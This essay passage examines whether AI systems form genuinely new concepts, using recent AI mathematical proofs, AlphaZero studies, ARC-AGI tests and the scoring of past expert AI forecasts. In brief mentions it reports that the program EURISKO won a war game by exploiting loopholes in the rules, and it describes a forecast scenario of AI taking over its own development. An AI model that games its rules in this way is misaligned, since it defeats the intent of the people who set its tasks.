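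Doubling the linear factor and halving the quadratic leaves the product unchanged, so Tao fixes the scaling by requiring the pair's resultant, a number that is zero when the factors share a root, to equal 1. The pairs that satisfy this condition don't form the ordinary flat space that the conjecture requires, so Tao takes a three-dimensional slice of them. One kind of slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, which he could verify by calculation but had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for. Written out in coordinates, the construction gives essentially Fable's map.

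The multiplication picture meets the second and third conditions well. It fits in a paragraph and replaces many unexplained cancellations with one surprising step. Its ingredients are old, though, and Fable may not have used it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI gave no explanation for its answer. They could explain which terms appear in the map but not their coefficients, which Tao's construction does produce. A blind search was so unlikely to succeed that Fable, or the people working with it, probably used some structure, but the formula alone can't show whether it was this one.

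### A code that specialists didn't recognise

The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, has a stronger claim to novelty. A unique game is a puzzle with many variables, in which each rule links two variables so that choosing a value for one leaves only one allowed value for the other. In some of these puzzles, a choice of values satisfies nearly all the rules, and in others no choice satisfies more than a few. The conjecture is, roughly, that telling these two kinds of puzzle apart is as hard as solving the hardest puzzles whose solutions are easy to check.

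Proofs of this kind often replace a variable with a code, a long string of bits that represents its value, and add a test that reads only a few of the bits. The best-known code is the long code. If a variable has three possible values, there are eight ways to label the values "yes" or "no", and the long code has one bit for each labeling. To encode value 2, each bit records the label that its labeling gives to 2. A noise test picks a labeling, changes a few of its labels at random, and checks that the string has the same bit for both versions. A proper encoding of 2 fails only when the label of 2 changes.

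Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had been working towards a proof for many years. On the evening of the release, she wrote to her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a "crazy recursive construction" (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). The code was neither the long code nor the short code, a more compact relative of the long code.

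Few people were better placed to recognise a borrowed idea, so her reaction is good evidence for the first condition. But it counts against the second, because she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and she had to ask OpenAI's model Astra for a sensible statement of what the test guarantees. Astra put one together from claims scattered throughout the paper, so the idea can be stated, although at first it took another AI system to do it.

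The code may also unify less than one would expect. The same release contained direct proofs of the conjecture's main applications that don't use the conjecture. Moshkovitz still thought there might be a proof using another code, based on half-spaces, that she considered natural. If someone finds one, the strange code may turn out to be unnecessary.

These were a specialist's first impressions, and Aaronson wrote the next day that humans had so far understood hardly any of the released proofs. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, had certified this one, so the proof works. But a reader can accept every line and still not know what the code is for.

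### An old trick, used twice

On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of another famous conjecture, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day. The conjecture concerns the permanent and the determinant, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas differ only in that the determinant's has some minus signs where the permanent's has plus signs. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that no reasonably small sequence of additions and multiplications could calculate permanents.

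Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the techniques in the two proofs looked similar, though he stressed how little he had understood so far. Both proofs seemed to use a difficult "compression" step followed by diagonalization, which he called "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalization means constructing something that differs from the first item on a list in one place, from the second in another, and so on, so that it can't be on the list. Georg Cantor used it in the nineteenth century to show that some infinities are larger than others.

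Any new concept would therefore have to be in the compression step. If two independent systems arrived at similar steps, that might suggest the idea is a natural one, as when separate cultures each form a concept of water. These systems weren't really independent, because both companies' models learned from much of the same mathematical literature.

### Find and Project

That same Monday, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, whose main idea has already been reused. The paper is about choosing the cheapest set of roads that connects every town in a network. A 1995 method that made random choices took time proportional to the number of roads, on average. The best method without random choices, from 2000, was slower by a factor that grows extremely slowly with the size of the network. The gap remained until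 2026, and Moshkovitz had spent about two years working on it.

Khanna and his colleagues wrote that their main ideas "were entirely generated by AI" (the model 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the work, then simplified and clarified it.

The central idea became known as the "Find and Project certificate". It relies on an old rule that if a road is the longest on some loop, you can discard it, because the rest of the loop already connects its ends. Suppose a 10 km road joins Ashby and Burton. Ashby is 3 km from one hub, Burton is 4 km from another, and a 6 km road followed by an 8 km road connects the two hubs. The detour is 21 km long, but its longest road is 8 km, so you can discard the direct road.

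Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, explains how the certificate does this for a whole network:

1. In the Find step, each town lists its cheapest connections to a fixed number of neighbours. The algorithm selects a small set of hubs, called portals, so that every full list contains at least one. With a million towns and lists of 700 neighbours, 20,000 portals would be enough.
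2. In the Project step, the algorithm replaces a road between two towns with a road between their portals, keeping its length. It does this only if neither town's link to its portal is longer than the road itself.
3. The algorithm applies the same procedure to the much smaller network of portals. If it finds that a projected road is unnecessary there, the original road is unnecessary too.

Some roads don't fit the scheme, and most of the difficulty is in showing that there are few enough of them to handle separately.

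This idea comes closest to meeting all four conditions. It can be stated in a few sentences and turns a large problem into small ones of the same kind. Choosing a few hubs that touch every list is a standard technique, so the new part is probably how the method projects roads and tracks the exceptions. Nobody had managed to combine these pieces into a solution in more than twenty years.

Within about a week, Zadeh had adapted the certificate for an algorithm that needs fewer than 5.824 comparisons of road lengths per road. Only days earlier, another researcher's version had guaranteed at most 944. This is reuse, but on the same problem. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which is about finding the quickest routes, cites the spanning-tree paper, though a citation alone doesn't show that it borrows the idea.

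### What a list of successes leaves out

The Unique Games proof was one of 372 results that OpenAI released on a single day. The list leaves out the problems on which the same systems failed, so we can't use it to work out how often they produce a new idea. The cases that experts discuss are selected further, because people write more readily about an "alien" code than about a competent proof that uses familiar methods, though such proofs may be far more common.

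Credit is also hard to assign. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) note in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that the original announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. Choosing a good question or suggesting where to look can be a large part of a discovery. Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot while writing his explanation. Khanna and his colleagues simplified Astra's work before publishing it, so they may deserve some of the credit for making Find and Project easy to state.

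Another idea in Zadeh's paper, about the fewest comparisons any algorithm needs, shows the difficulty. For example, six towns with a road between every pair have 15 roads. Suppose the towns are split into two groups of three. The roads inside one group are the shortest, those inside the other are longer, and the nine between the groups are the longest. An algorithm needs two comparisons to find the longest road in each group and eight to find the shortest road between the groups, or 12 in total. There are ten ways to split the towns, and the finished tree shows which one was used, so the algorithm must have at least 10 × 2¹² = 40,960 possible endings. Since 15 comparisons allow only 2¹⁵ = 32,768, some arrangement of road lengths needs at least 16 comparisons, more than one per road.

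Zadeh nested such splits 40 levels deep to prove that some large networks require more than 1.641 comparisons per road. The idea is compact and looks reusable. But Zadeh writes in the acknowledgement only that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex helped develop the arguments, prepare the calculations and draft the text, so a reader can't tell whether the idea came from Zadeh or a model.

Mathematicians needed generations to discover how widely some of their concepts applied, and the best of these cases is less than two weeks old. AI could speed up this process, since people now use it to write follow-up papers within days. But if a researcher asks a model to extend an idea that a similar model produced, the extension doesn't show that people find the idea useful.

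The dates also don't show that people couldn't have formed these ideas. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own while the AI proof was still a rumour. People were still making progress in the same area and might have reached some of these ideas later.

### Concepts from AlphaZero

It is easier to credit a concept to an AI system when the system learned without human examples. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules by playing against itself, so it formed any chess concepts it has beyond the rules during training. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that strong human players lacked.

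They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with lines it had considered and rejected. Then they searched for patterns of internal activity that were consistently stronger in the chosen lines. Each such pattern was a candidate concept, and it had to pass two tests:

- It had to be teachable. The researchers trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions where the pattern was strong. They kept the candidate if this student became better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in other positions of the same kind.
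- It had to be new. They checked whether patterns common in human games could reproduce the candidate as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games could. If they could, the researchers rejected it.

Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

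This is some of the best evidence that a machine can form a concept in the strict sense. AlphaZero had grouped positions in a way nobody had taught it, and people could learn something from the grouping through examples alone. The evidence that people learned is weaker. Only four players took part, and they solved a small number of puzzles, so they could have improved partly by chance or by getting used to the type of move AlphaZero tends to play. The test of novelty compared AlphaZero with a collection of human games, and players might know ideas that rarely appear in such games. The researchers conveyed the concepts through positions without defining them in words, so it is also unclear what a grandmaster would call them.

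Chess also made the extraction much easier. AlphaZero compares good moves with worse ones, which gave the researchers thousands of contrasts to use. A language model writing a proof doesn't leave as clear a record of the ideas it rejected.

### Training on the past

Another approach is to have a model try to repeat a discovery people have already made. Researchers would train it only on text from before the discovery, give it the facts available at the time, and see whether it arrives at the idea. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a model whose knowledge stops in 1911, to see whether it could come up with general relativity as Einstein did in 1915. Such an experiment would also record failures, which a collection of successes leaves out. Researchers could run it many times, on many discoveries, and calculate a success rate.

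This test is hard to do well. Later text can get into the training data if an old book has a modern introduction or a library has the wrong date for a document, and a few sentences about curved space could be enough to spoil the test. The question can also give away part of the answer. Asking the model to reconcile gravity with the speed of light reveals which problem matters, which was part of what Einstein had to work out.

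A failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's language models learn from, so a model trained only on that text might fail to find relativity because it was bad at physics in general. To rule this out, researchers would first have to check that it could solve ordinary problems from the physics textbooks of the time.

Open problems avoid the leaks because no document contains the answer, so nobody had to clean the training data before Astra worked on spanning trees. But specialists have to judge afterward what is new, whereas with relativity they would know exactly what to look for. A useful compromise would be to test current models on ideas that people published after the models' training ended. Researchers could then test the models at their full ability and still have a human idea to compare with their answers. They would have to make sure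 that the idea hadn't circulated earlier in talks or drafts.

### ARC-AGI-4 and the invention gap

ARC Prize plans a more controlled test, ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report from 6 December). The test targets what the organisers call the "invention gap" between applying known ideas and creating new ones. They believe the AI of 2026 had shown that it could work exhaustively through open problems once people had formalised them.

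In the mathematical cases, people had stated the Jacobian conjecture, the Unique Games Conjecture and the spanning-tree problem precisely, and decided they were worth solving, long before any model tried. Find and Project shows that a model can still have a new idea within a problem someone else posed. None of these cases tests whether a model can notice that existing concepts are inadequate and pose a better problem.

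The earlier ARC-AGI tests don't measure this either, because their designers had already invented the rules. On version 3, GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score using the adapter. In the Standard harness it scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%, so most of the remaining room for improvement there seems to involve memory.

A test of invention is hard to score. If the designers choose the correct idea in advance, a solver can pass by finding that idea. This could still show that the solver formed a concept that was new to it, but only if nothing similar appears in its training data. If the designers accept any idea that works, they have to score the result, and a solver may get a good result without a good idea. Lenat's program EURISKO, for example, won a war game largely by exploiting loopholes in the rules.

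The designers could get round this by letting the solver invent whatever it likes on a first set of tasks, then giving it a second set that is too hard to solve quickly without a suitable idea. They could compare solvers that keep their notes from the first set with solvers that start afresh. They could also give one solver's notes to another solver or to a person. If the notes helped the recipient with unfamiliar tasks, the designers would know, without waiting years, that the notes contained something that could be stated and reused.

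## Expert surveys and forecasts, and how they turned out

Until there is a good test of invention, predictions of when machines will form concepts well have to rely partly on what experts expect. Expert forecasts go back to the Dartmouth group's hope of a significant advance in one summer, and the dates set by many later ones have now passed. A forecast can be judged only if it says what will happen and by when. Researchers have often specified both for skills such as translation or poker, but rarely for anything to do with concepts.

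### Hanson's question

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson began asking AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come in the last twenty years, compared with how far it had to go to reach human-level ability. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists about fifteen answers, the last from 2017. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies forecasts about AI.)

Melanie Mitchell answered in 2012 for analogical reasoning, her own field. She thought it had covered 5% of the distance, with about no acceleration. If a subfield covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps going at the same pace, the time left is

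20 × (1 − *f*)/*f* years.

With 95% still to go, that makes 380 years for analogical reasoning, which would reach human level in 2392. The same formula gives very different results for some of the other respondents:

| Respondent | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
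| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | 1% | 1,980 |

The results are very sensitive to the guess. If Mitchell had said 4%, the answer would have been 480 years, and if she had said 6%, 313. They are even more sensitive to the assumption of a constant pace. If analogical reasoning covered 10% of the distance in the next twenty years, 20% in the twenty after that, and kept doubling, it would need about 66 years instead of 380. If the pace doubled every five years, it would need about 26.

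Mitchell said she saw no acceleration, so a constant pace was a fair reading of her answer. But the past twenty years can't show whether the pace will be the same over the next twenty. AI Impacts wrote in 2014 that only one respondent had observed acceleration, in robotic grasping. Three later respondents also reported it, in data analysis, language and robotics.

The other difficulty is that Hanson's question left each respondent to decide what counted as human level. If it meant solving letter-string puzzles, machines reached human level in analogical reasoning within about fourteen years, since GPT-5.4 scored 97% in 2026 on problems where people had scored 51.5%. Mitchell probably meant a good deal more, such as noticing without a prompt that one situation resembles another. In that case the 5% may have been about right, but without a defined endpoint we can't tell how much of the distance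 machines have covered since.

### The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts and its collaborators later asked many more researchers about tasks with fuller descriptions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, which 352 people answered in 2016. All had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported two more, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. About 15% of those contacted in 2023 responded.

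Survey respondents estimated when tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded labs could build a system to do them within a year if it chose to. Some gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this, and others gave the chance of it happening within 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

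The two ways of asking give different results, though they should give the same one. In 2023 the surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who named years put a 50% chance of this 17 years away, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away. The combined forecast was 2047. For automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast was 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the dates depend on judgement calls in fitting and averaging the curves. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all the surveys, sees little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

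The 2023 survey also included a version of Hanson's question. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human level their area had covered since they began working in it, which for the median respondent was five years earlier. The median projection was 19 years, whereas the same method had given centuries for some fields in 2012. The 2023 projection was shorter partly because respondents were looking back over a shorter and busier period.

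Respondents also compared the first and second halves of their time in the field. In 2023, 60% said progress had been faster in the second half, and 17% said the first. This is some of the only direct survey evidence about acceleration, but respondents in 2016 reported it slightly more often (67% to 10%). If most researchers always feel that their field is speeding up, their answers are weak evidence about any particular year.

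### Milestones close to concept learning

None of the tasks was forming a concept in the strict sense. The nearest were about learning from very few examples and working out unfamiliar rules:

| Task | 2016 forecast for even odds | 2023 forecast for even odds | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an object in real scenes after seeing one labelled picture of it | about 2025 | by 2033 | Probably feasible, but hard to test fairly |
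| Play an unfamiliar computer game as well as a human novice within ten minutes | about 2028 | by 2033 | Done for small puzzle games |
| Explore a virtual world and write down the equations that govern it | about 2031 | after 2033 | Probably feasible |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which theorems to prove | about 2059 | after 2033 | Proving done, choosing unclear |

The 2016 dates come from the median number of years that Grace and colleagues reported for each task. Only 31 to 52 people answered each question, so a difference of a year or two means little. For all but six of 39 tasks, respondents in 2023 gave AI at least an even chance of success within ten years. The six exceptions included the virtual world and the theorems.

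In the example for the first task, a system is shown one image of a platypus and should then recognise platypuses in nature photographs about as well as a person would. It is allowed to train on labelled images of other objects. But the models of 2026 have certainly trained on pictures of platypuses, so a fair test needs an object absent from their training data. The 2016 forecast was for about 2025, and without such a test we can't clearly say whether it was right.

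The first forecast to come due was for a simpler task, sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes. Respondents to one version of the 2016 question gave AI an even chance of being able to do this within four and a half years. Patrick Levermore checked the forecasts in February 2023 and judged that AI could do it.

ARC-AGI-3 is close to the second task, because a player has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with one harness in September 2026, two years ahead of the 2016 forecast. But the survey task was broader, covering a randomly selected computer game, "including difficult ones". Many of those require fast reactions in a three-dimensional world, whereas ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based.

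The virtual-world task is the one most like forming a theory. A system might drop and throw balls in a simulation and then write down Newton's laws of motion. Astra did something similar when it explored games and recorded their mechanics as symbolic rules. A well-funded lab could therefore very probably build a system for this task now, at least four years ahead of the forecast. But Newton's laws are a poor test because they are in every language model's training data, so a model might only have to recognise the situation and recall them. A simulation with invented laws would be better.

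Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and researchers' forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier. But among respondents who answered by naming years, forecasts for the tasks closest to concept learning barely changed. The average moved about a year earlier for recognising an object seen once, and about three and a half years later for discovering a law in the virtual world. Both changes could be due to chance. ChatGPT seems to have persuaded researchers that AI would soon write and program well, without changing their view of how soon it would learn from one example or discover a law.

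*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a smaller survey from 2019, has even less data on these tasks. In one group, only three people gave dates for when AI would learn from a single example. Their median estimate for a 50% chance was 2029, ten years after the survey.

### Scoring the 2016 answers

Levermore (2023) graded the 2016 forecasts for all 32 short-term tasks with the Brier score, the usual measure for forecasts that give probabilities. For one forecast, it is

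(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for a set of forecasts is the average. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Anyone can get 0.25 by saying 50% every time.

Levermore took the answers from people who had named years and worked out the chance they implied after five and a half years. For grouping unfamiliar objects, the median respondent had given a 50% chance by 4.5 years and a 90% chance by 6.5. The implied chance at 5.5 years fell between the two, and he rounded it down to 50%. He judged that AI could do the task, so the forecast scored (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. For recognising an object seen once, the implied chance was 10% and he judged that AI couldn't yet do it, so the forecast scored 0.01. The virtual-world forecast scored 0.01 in the same way.

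Over all 32 tasks, the score was 0.21. He estimated that the experts had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and he counted ten that were. The score would have worsened to about 0.27 if every forecast date had been one and a half times as far away, and to 0.29 if every date had been closer by the same factor. So in early 2023, the researchers' 2016 forecasts appeared to be neither too early nor too late overall.

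However, giving every task a 31% chance, the share that turned out to be feasible, would also have scored about 0.21. Giving every task a 28% chance, based only on the experts' expected total of nine, would have scored 0.22. The experts estimated the number of feasible tasks well, but their knowledge of which ones added almost nothing to the score. Levermore's rounding may have hidden some of that knowledge. When he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31, so the experts weren't just guessing. They underestimated progress in writing text and code and overestimated it in playing games and in robotics.

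Some of his judgments were debatable. Three months after ChatGPT's release, he counted writing a good high-school history essay as not yet feasible. He thought the true number of feasible tasks might be anywhere from 7 to 15.

For comparison, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* gives scores of 0.207 and 0.182 for two ways of combining the AI forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict events. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) gave his own forecasts a score of 0.22. The scores can't be used to rank the forecasters, because they answered different questions and anyone can score well on easy ones.

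### A "GPT-type" model

Mitchell's 2023 prediction that GPT-type models would not soon solve the ARC puzzles is much more closely related to concepts than most of the survey tasks are. Somebody could have turned it into a proper forecast by giving a 10% chance that a "GPT-type" model would score at least 85% on the first version of ARC by the end of 2024.

That December, an early version of o3 scored 87.5%. Nobody had defined "GPT-type", so the forecast's score depends on whether the term includes reasoning models. If it does, the event happened and the forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, which is very bad; if it doesn't, the event didn't happen and the same forecast scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, which is excellent, with no difference in the forecaster's skill.

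The forecast's resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the event has happened, leave more than the type of model unclear. That version of o3 passed 85% only by exceeding the official limit on computing power, so a forecast that mentioned cost could have resolved differently. Usable criteria might specify any language model, with or without extra training in reasoning, at any cost, on ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles. Such a description is much clearer than a name like "GPT-type". In 2023 that name suggested a model that answered straight away, but OpenAI has since given the GPT name to its reasoning models too, and hardly anyone would now deny that GPT-6.2 is a GPT-type model.

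Even with perfect criteria, a single forecast is weak evidence of how good the forecaster is. Someone who correctly gives an event a 10% chance will score 0.81 the one time in ten that it happens, but would average 0.09 over many such forecasts.

Mitchell gave no probability or date, so her prediction can't be given a Brier score. It was reasonable for the models she knew, but if she meant it to cover whatever OpenAI built next, it was proved wrong within two years.

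### Hofstadter, Chollet and Marcus

Douglas Hofstadter, who supervised Mitchell's work on Copycat, made one of the clearest mistakes. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he speculated that no chess program would be able to beat every player. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might get bored of chess and prefer to talk about poetry. He gave no date, but a single program that was unbeatable at chess and useless at everything else would refute his claim. Deep Blue came close enough in 1997 and later programs removed any doubt, which showed that he was wrong about how chess relates to the rest of intelligence, not just about timing.

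In 2022 Hofstadter still argued in The Economist that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about, after it gave solemn answers to nonsensical questions. In an interview the following year, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he feared AI would soon leave people far behind. This reversed what he had believed for most of his career, so it deserves attention as testimony. As a forecast it is vaguer than the one about chess, because no particular result would show that AI had left people behind.

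In 2025 François Chollet also shortened his estimate of the time to AGI, from about ten years to about five. In June 2024 he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because its success had drawn attention and money to language models and away from other ideas. Nobody can check that claim, because it compares what happened with a world in which language models were less popular.

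His best forecast was much narrower. When ARC Prize announced o3's score in December 2024, he wrote that the harder second version of the test might reduce o3's score to below 30%, even with a lot of computing power. Three months later ARC Prize released that version, and the o3 model that OpenAI sold to the public scored about 3%. His forecast, however, was about the early version of o3 at high computing power, which OpenAI never released. He had also seen early data and was designing the test himself, so the forecast doesn't show unusual foresight, but it does show that a critic can specify a system, a test and a threshold.

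In the same announcement, Chollet wrote that AGI would have arrived when people could no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That criterion doesn't give a date, and it is hard to apply because failing to think of such a task doesn't prove that none exists. ARC Prize was still planning a new task of this kind at the end of 2026.

Gary Marcus has offered to bet money on dated forecasts, though people often accuse him of vagueness. In 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not arrive by then. Marcus listed five tasks, including answering questions about a novel reliably and cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk would win if AI could do three of them in 2029. Musk didn't take the bet.

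Brundage, the forecaster who had graded himself in 2018, did agree to a bet with Marcus in December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that AI is now much closer to doing this. Others call for books that could win a Pulitzer Prize and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel, and people may disagree about whether an AI's work is good enough.

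Neither deadline has passed, so Marcus's most careful forecasts can't be scored yet. His looser statements have done worse. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". About a year later AI had settled hundreds of open problems. Marcus's essay of March 2022, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, is harder to judge because he didn't name a score that the networks would fail to reach. Anyone who thinks that ever larger networks drove AI's progress will say he was wrong, while Marcus can reply that the companies also had to add reasoning, code and search.

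The sceptic predicted in 2017 that human-level AI would need a breakthrough in our understanding of concepts. That forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because people can still disagree about what counts as a breakthrough.

### Which way the errors ran

Most forecasts made between 2023 and 2025 that were precise enough to judge underestimated AI progress. The largest error was in mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024, and Todd reports that the median forecast among more than 1,000 respondents was that AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow.

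Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If the published solution counts, his forecast scores (0.07 − 1)² = 0.86, worse than the imaginary forecast about ARC. He had assumed there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Many critics assumed the same, which was sensible before there was evidence either way.

Forecasts of benchmark scores were also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. According to its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed, though the set of problems changes over time. On FrontierMath,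 a test of advanced mathematics, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best models had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and reached 94% in September 2026.

Todd thinks superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most and AI researchers somewhat less. He thinks only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and then only slightly. He had argued for years that AI might advance quickly, and he chose which forecasts to discuss, so his essay isn't a neutral sample of forecasts. But he also reports that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now.

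Some detailed forecasts instead predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, compared its numbers with what had happened and found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had more data and put it at about 75%. That pace is still extremely fast, and the scenario was closer to what happened than most surveys were, or than the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s, which were too fast by decades.

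Past errors don't suggest a simple correction for expert forecasts. Doubling experts' timelines, as the Dartmouth predictions might suggest, would have worked badly for mathematics after 2024. Halving them now may work badly for robots, which lagged behind the 2016 forecasts for years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups, surveyed in April and May 2026, had raised their expectations of AI's impact since the previous summer. They were responding to results that had made their earlier forecasts look slow, and their new forecasts could be wrong in either direction.

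The forecasts that were easiest to score had the least to do with concept formation. It is easy to check whether a model has solved 33% of a set of programming problems or, with a proof checker, whether it has proved a theorem. Among the forecasts that can be scored, the one about solving an open problem in mathematics came closest to concept formation, but such a problem can be solved without a new concept. Mitchell's 5%, her remark about GPT-type models and Hofstadter's fears were closer to the subject but can't be scored. We therefore know that experts have recently underestimated how fast AI would learn to solve hard problems, but we don't know whether the same is true of forming concepts.

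## Whether more research interest produces faster progress

Some people expected a breakthrough in concept formation because they thought hardly anyone had tried. Minsky thought in 1982 that too few researchers were writing programs that reason by analogy, and Mitchell later made much the same complaint. If neglect explains the slow progress, more people and money should speed it up. A shared test should also help, because it lets researchers see which ideas work and copy them.

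### A formula for research

Economists often describe research with a production function, a formula that relates the effort going into an activity to what comes out. A common version is

*g* = *c* × *S*ᵃ / *L*ᵇ

where *g* is the rate of progress per year, *S* is the amount of research effort, *L* is the level the field has already reached, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* is below 1 if extra researchers partly repeat each other's work. The exponent *b* is above 0 if ideas get harder to find as the field advances.

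Suppose a field is improving by 10% a year when its research effort suddenly rises eightfold. If *a* is 2/3, progress becomes four times as fast, or 40% a year. If *a* is 1/3, it only doubles, to 20% a year.

A surge of interest can speed up progress, but the faster pace won't last unless *b* is zero. If *b* is 1, the rate of progress halves every time the level doubles. With *a* at 1/3, the field would be back to 10% a year after five years, at twice its original level. With *a* at 2/3, that would take seven and a half years, and the field would reach four times its original level. Effort would have to grow by about a third every year just to keep progress at 10% a year with *a* at 1/3.

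A breakthrough may be more like winning a lottery than like steady growth. If ten groups each have a 1% chance of finding the crucial idea in a given year, the chance that at least one finds it is just under 10%. With eighty groups, it is 55%. This assumes the groups try different things. If all eighty refine the same method and it can't work, the extra seventy don't raise the chance of a breakthrough.

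Nobody has a unit for how well machines form concepts, so *L* can't be measured directly. People use test scores instead. In ARC Prize's contests, a well-documented case, interest and scores both rose.

### Interest and scores in the ARC Prize contests

ARC Prize has held a contest every year since 2024 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Entrants submit programs that must solve hidden puzzles without internet access. This shared test attracted effort, at least by its organiser's account. After the first contest, ARC Prize (2024) reported that at least seven well-funded startups had changed their priorities to work on the puzzles, and that several large companies had started internal projects.

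The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from ARC Prize, and those for 2026 come from Faisal. The 2026 counts cover two competitions, one on the grid puzzles and one on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

| Year | Teams | Entries | Papers | Puzzles | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,430 | 17,789 | 47 | Version 1 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | 1,455 | 15,154 | 90 | Version 2 | 24.03% |
| 2026 | 8,466 | 98,208 | 708 | Version 2 | 91.25% |

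In 2025 the number of papers almost doubled, but the number of teams hardly changed and entries fell by 15%, so interest may not have risen that year. In 2026 all three rose steeply, and the number of papers grew nearly eightfold. Prize money rose even faster, from the $25,000 that the top-scoring team received in 2025 to the $425,000 that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offered for first place in 2026.

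Yi-Chia Chen won in 2026 with a score of 91.25% on the private puzzles, and three other teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes the award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. At first glance, this fits the argument from neglect, since there were eight times as many papers and the score was nearly four times as high.

### What the entrants added

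Entrants couldn't send the puzzles to a commercial model, but they could build on any model small enough to run on the contest's four graphics chips within the twelve-hour limit. The models available for download improved greatly between the two contests, mainly because of work by companies such as Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, rather than by people competing for the prize.

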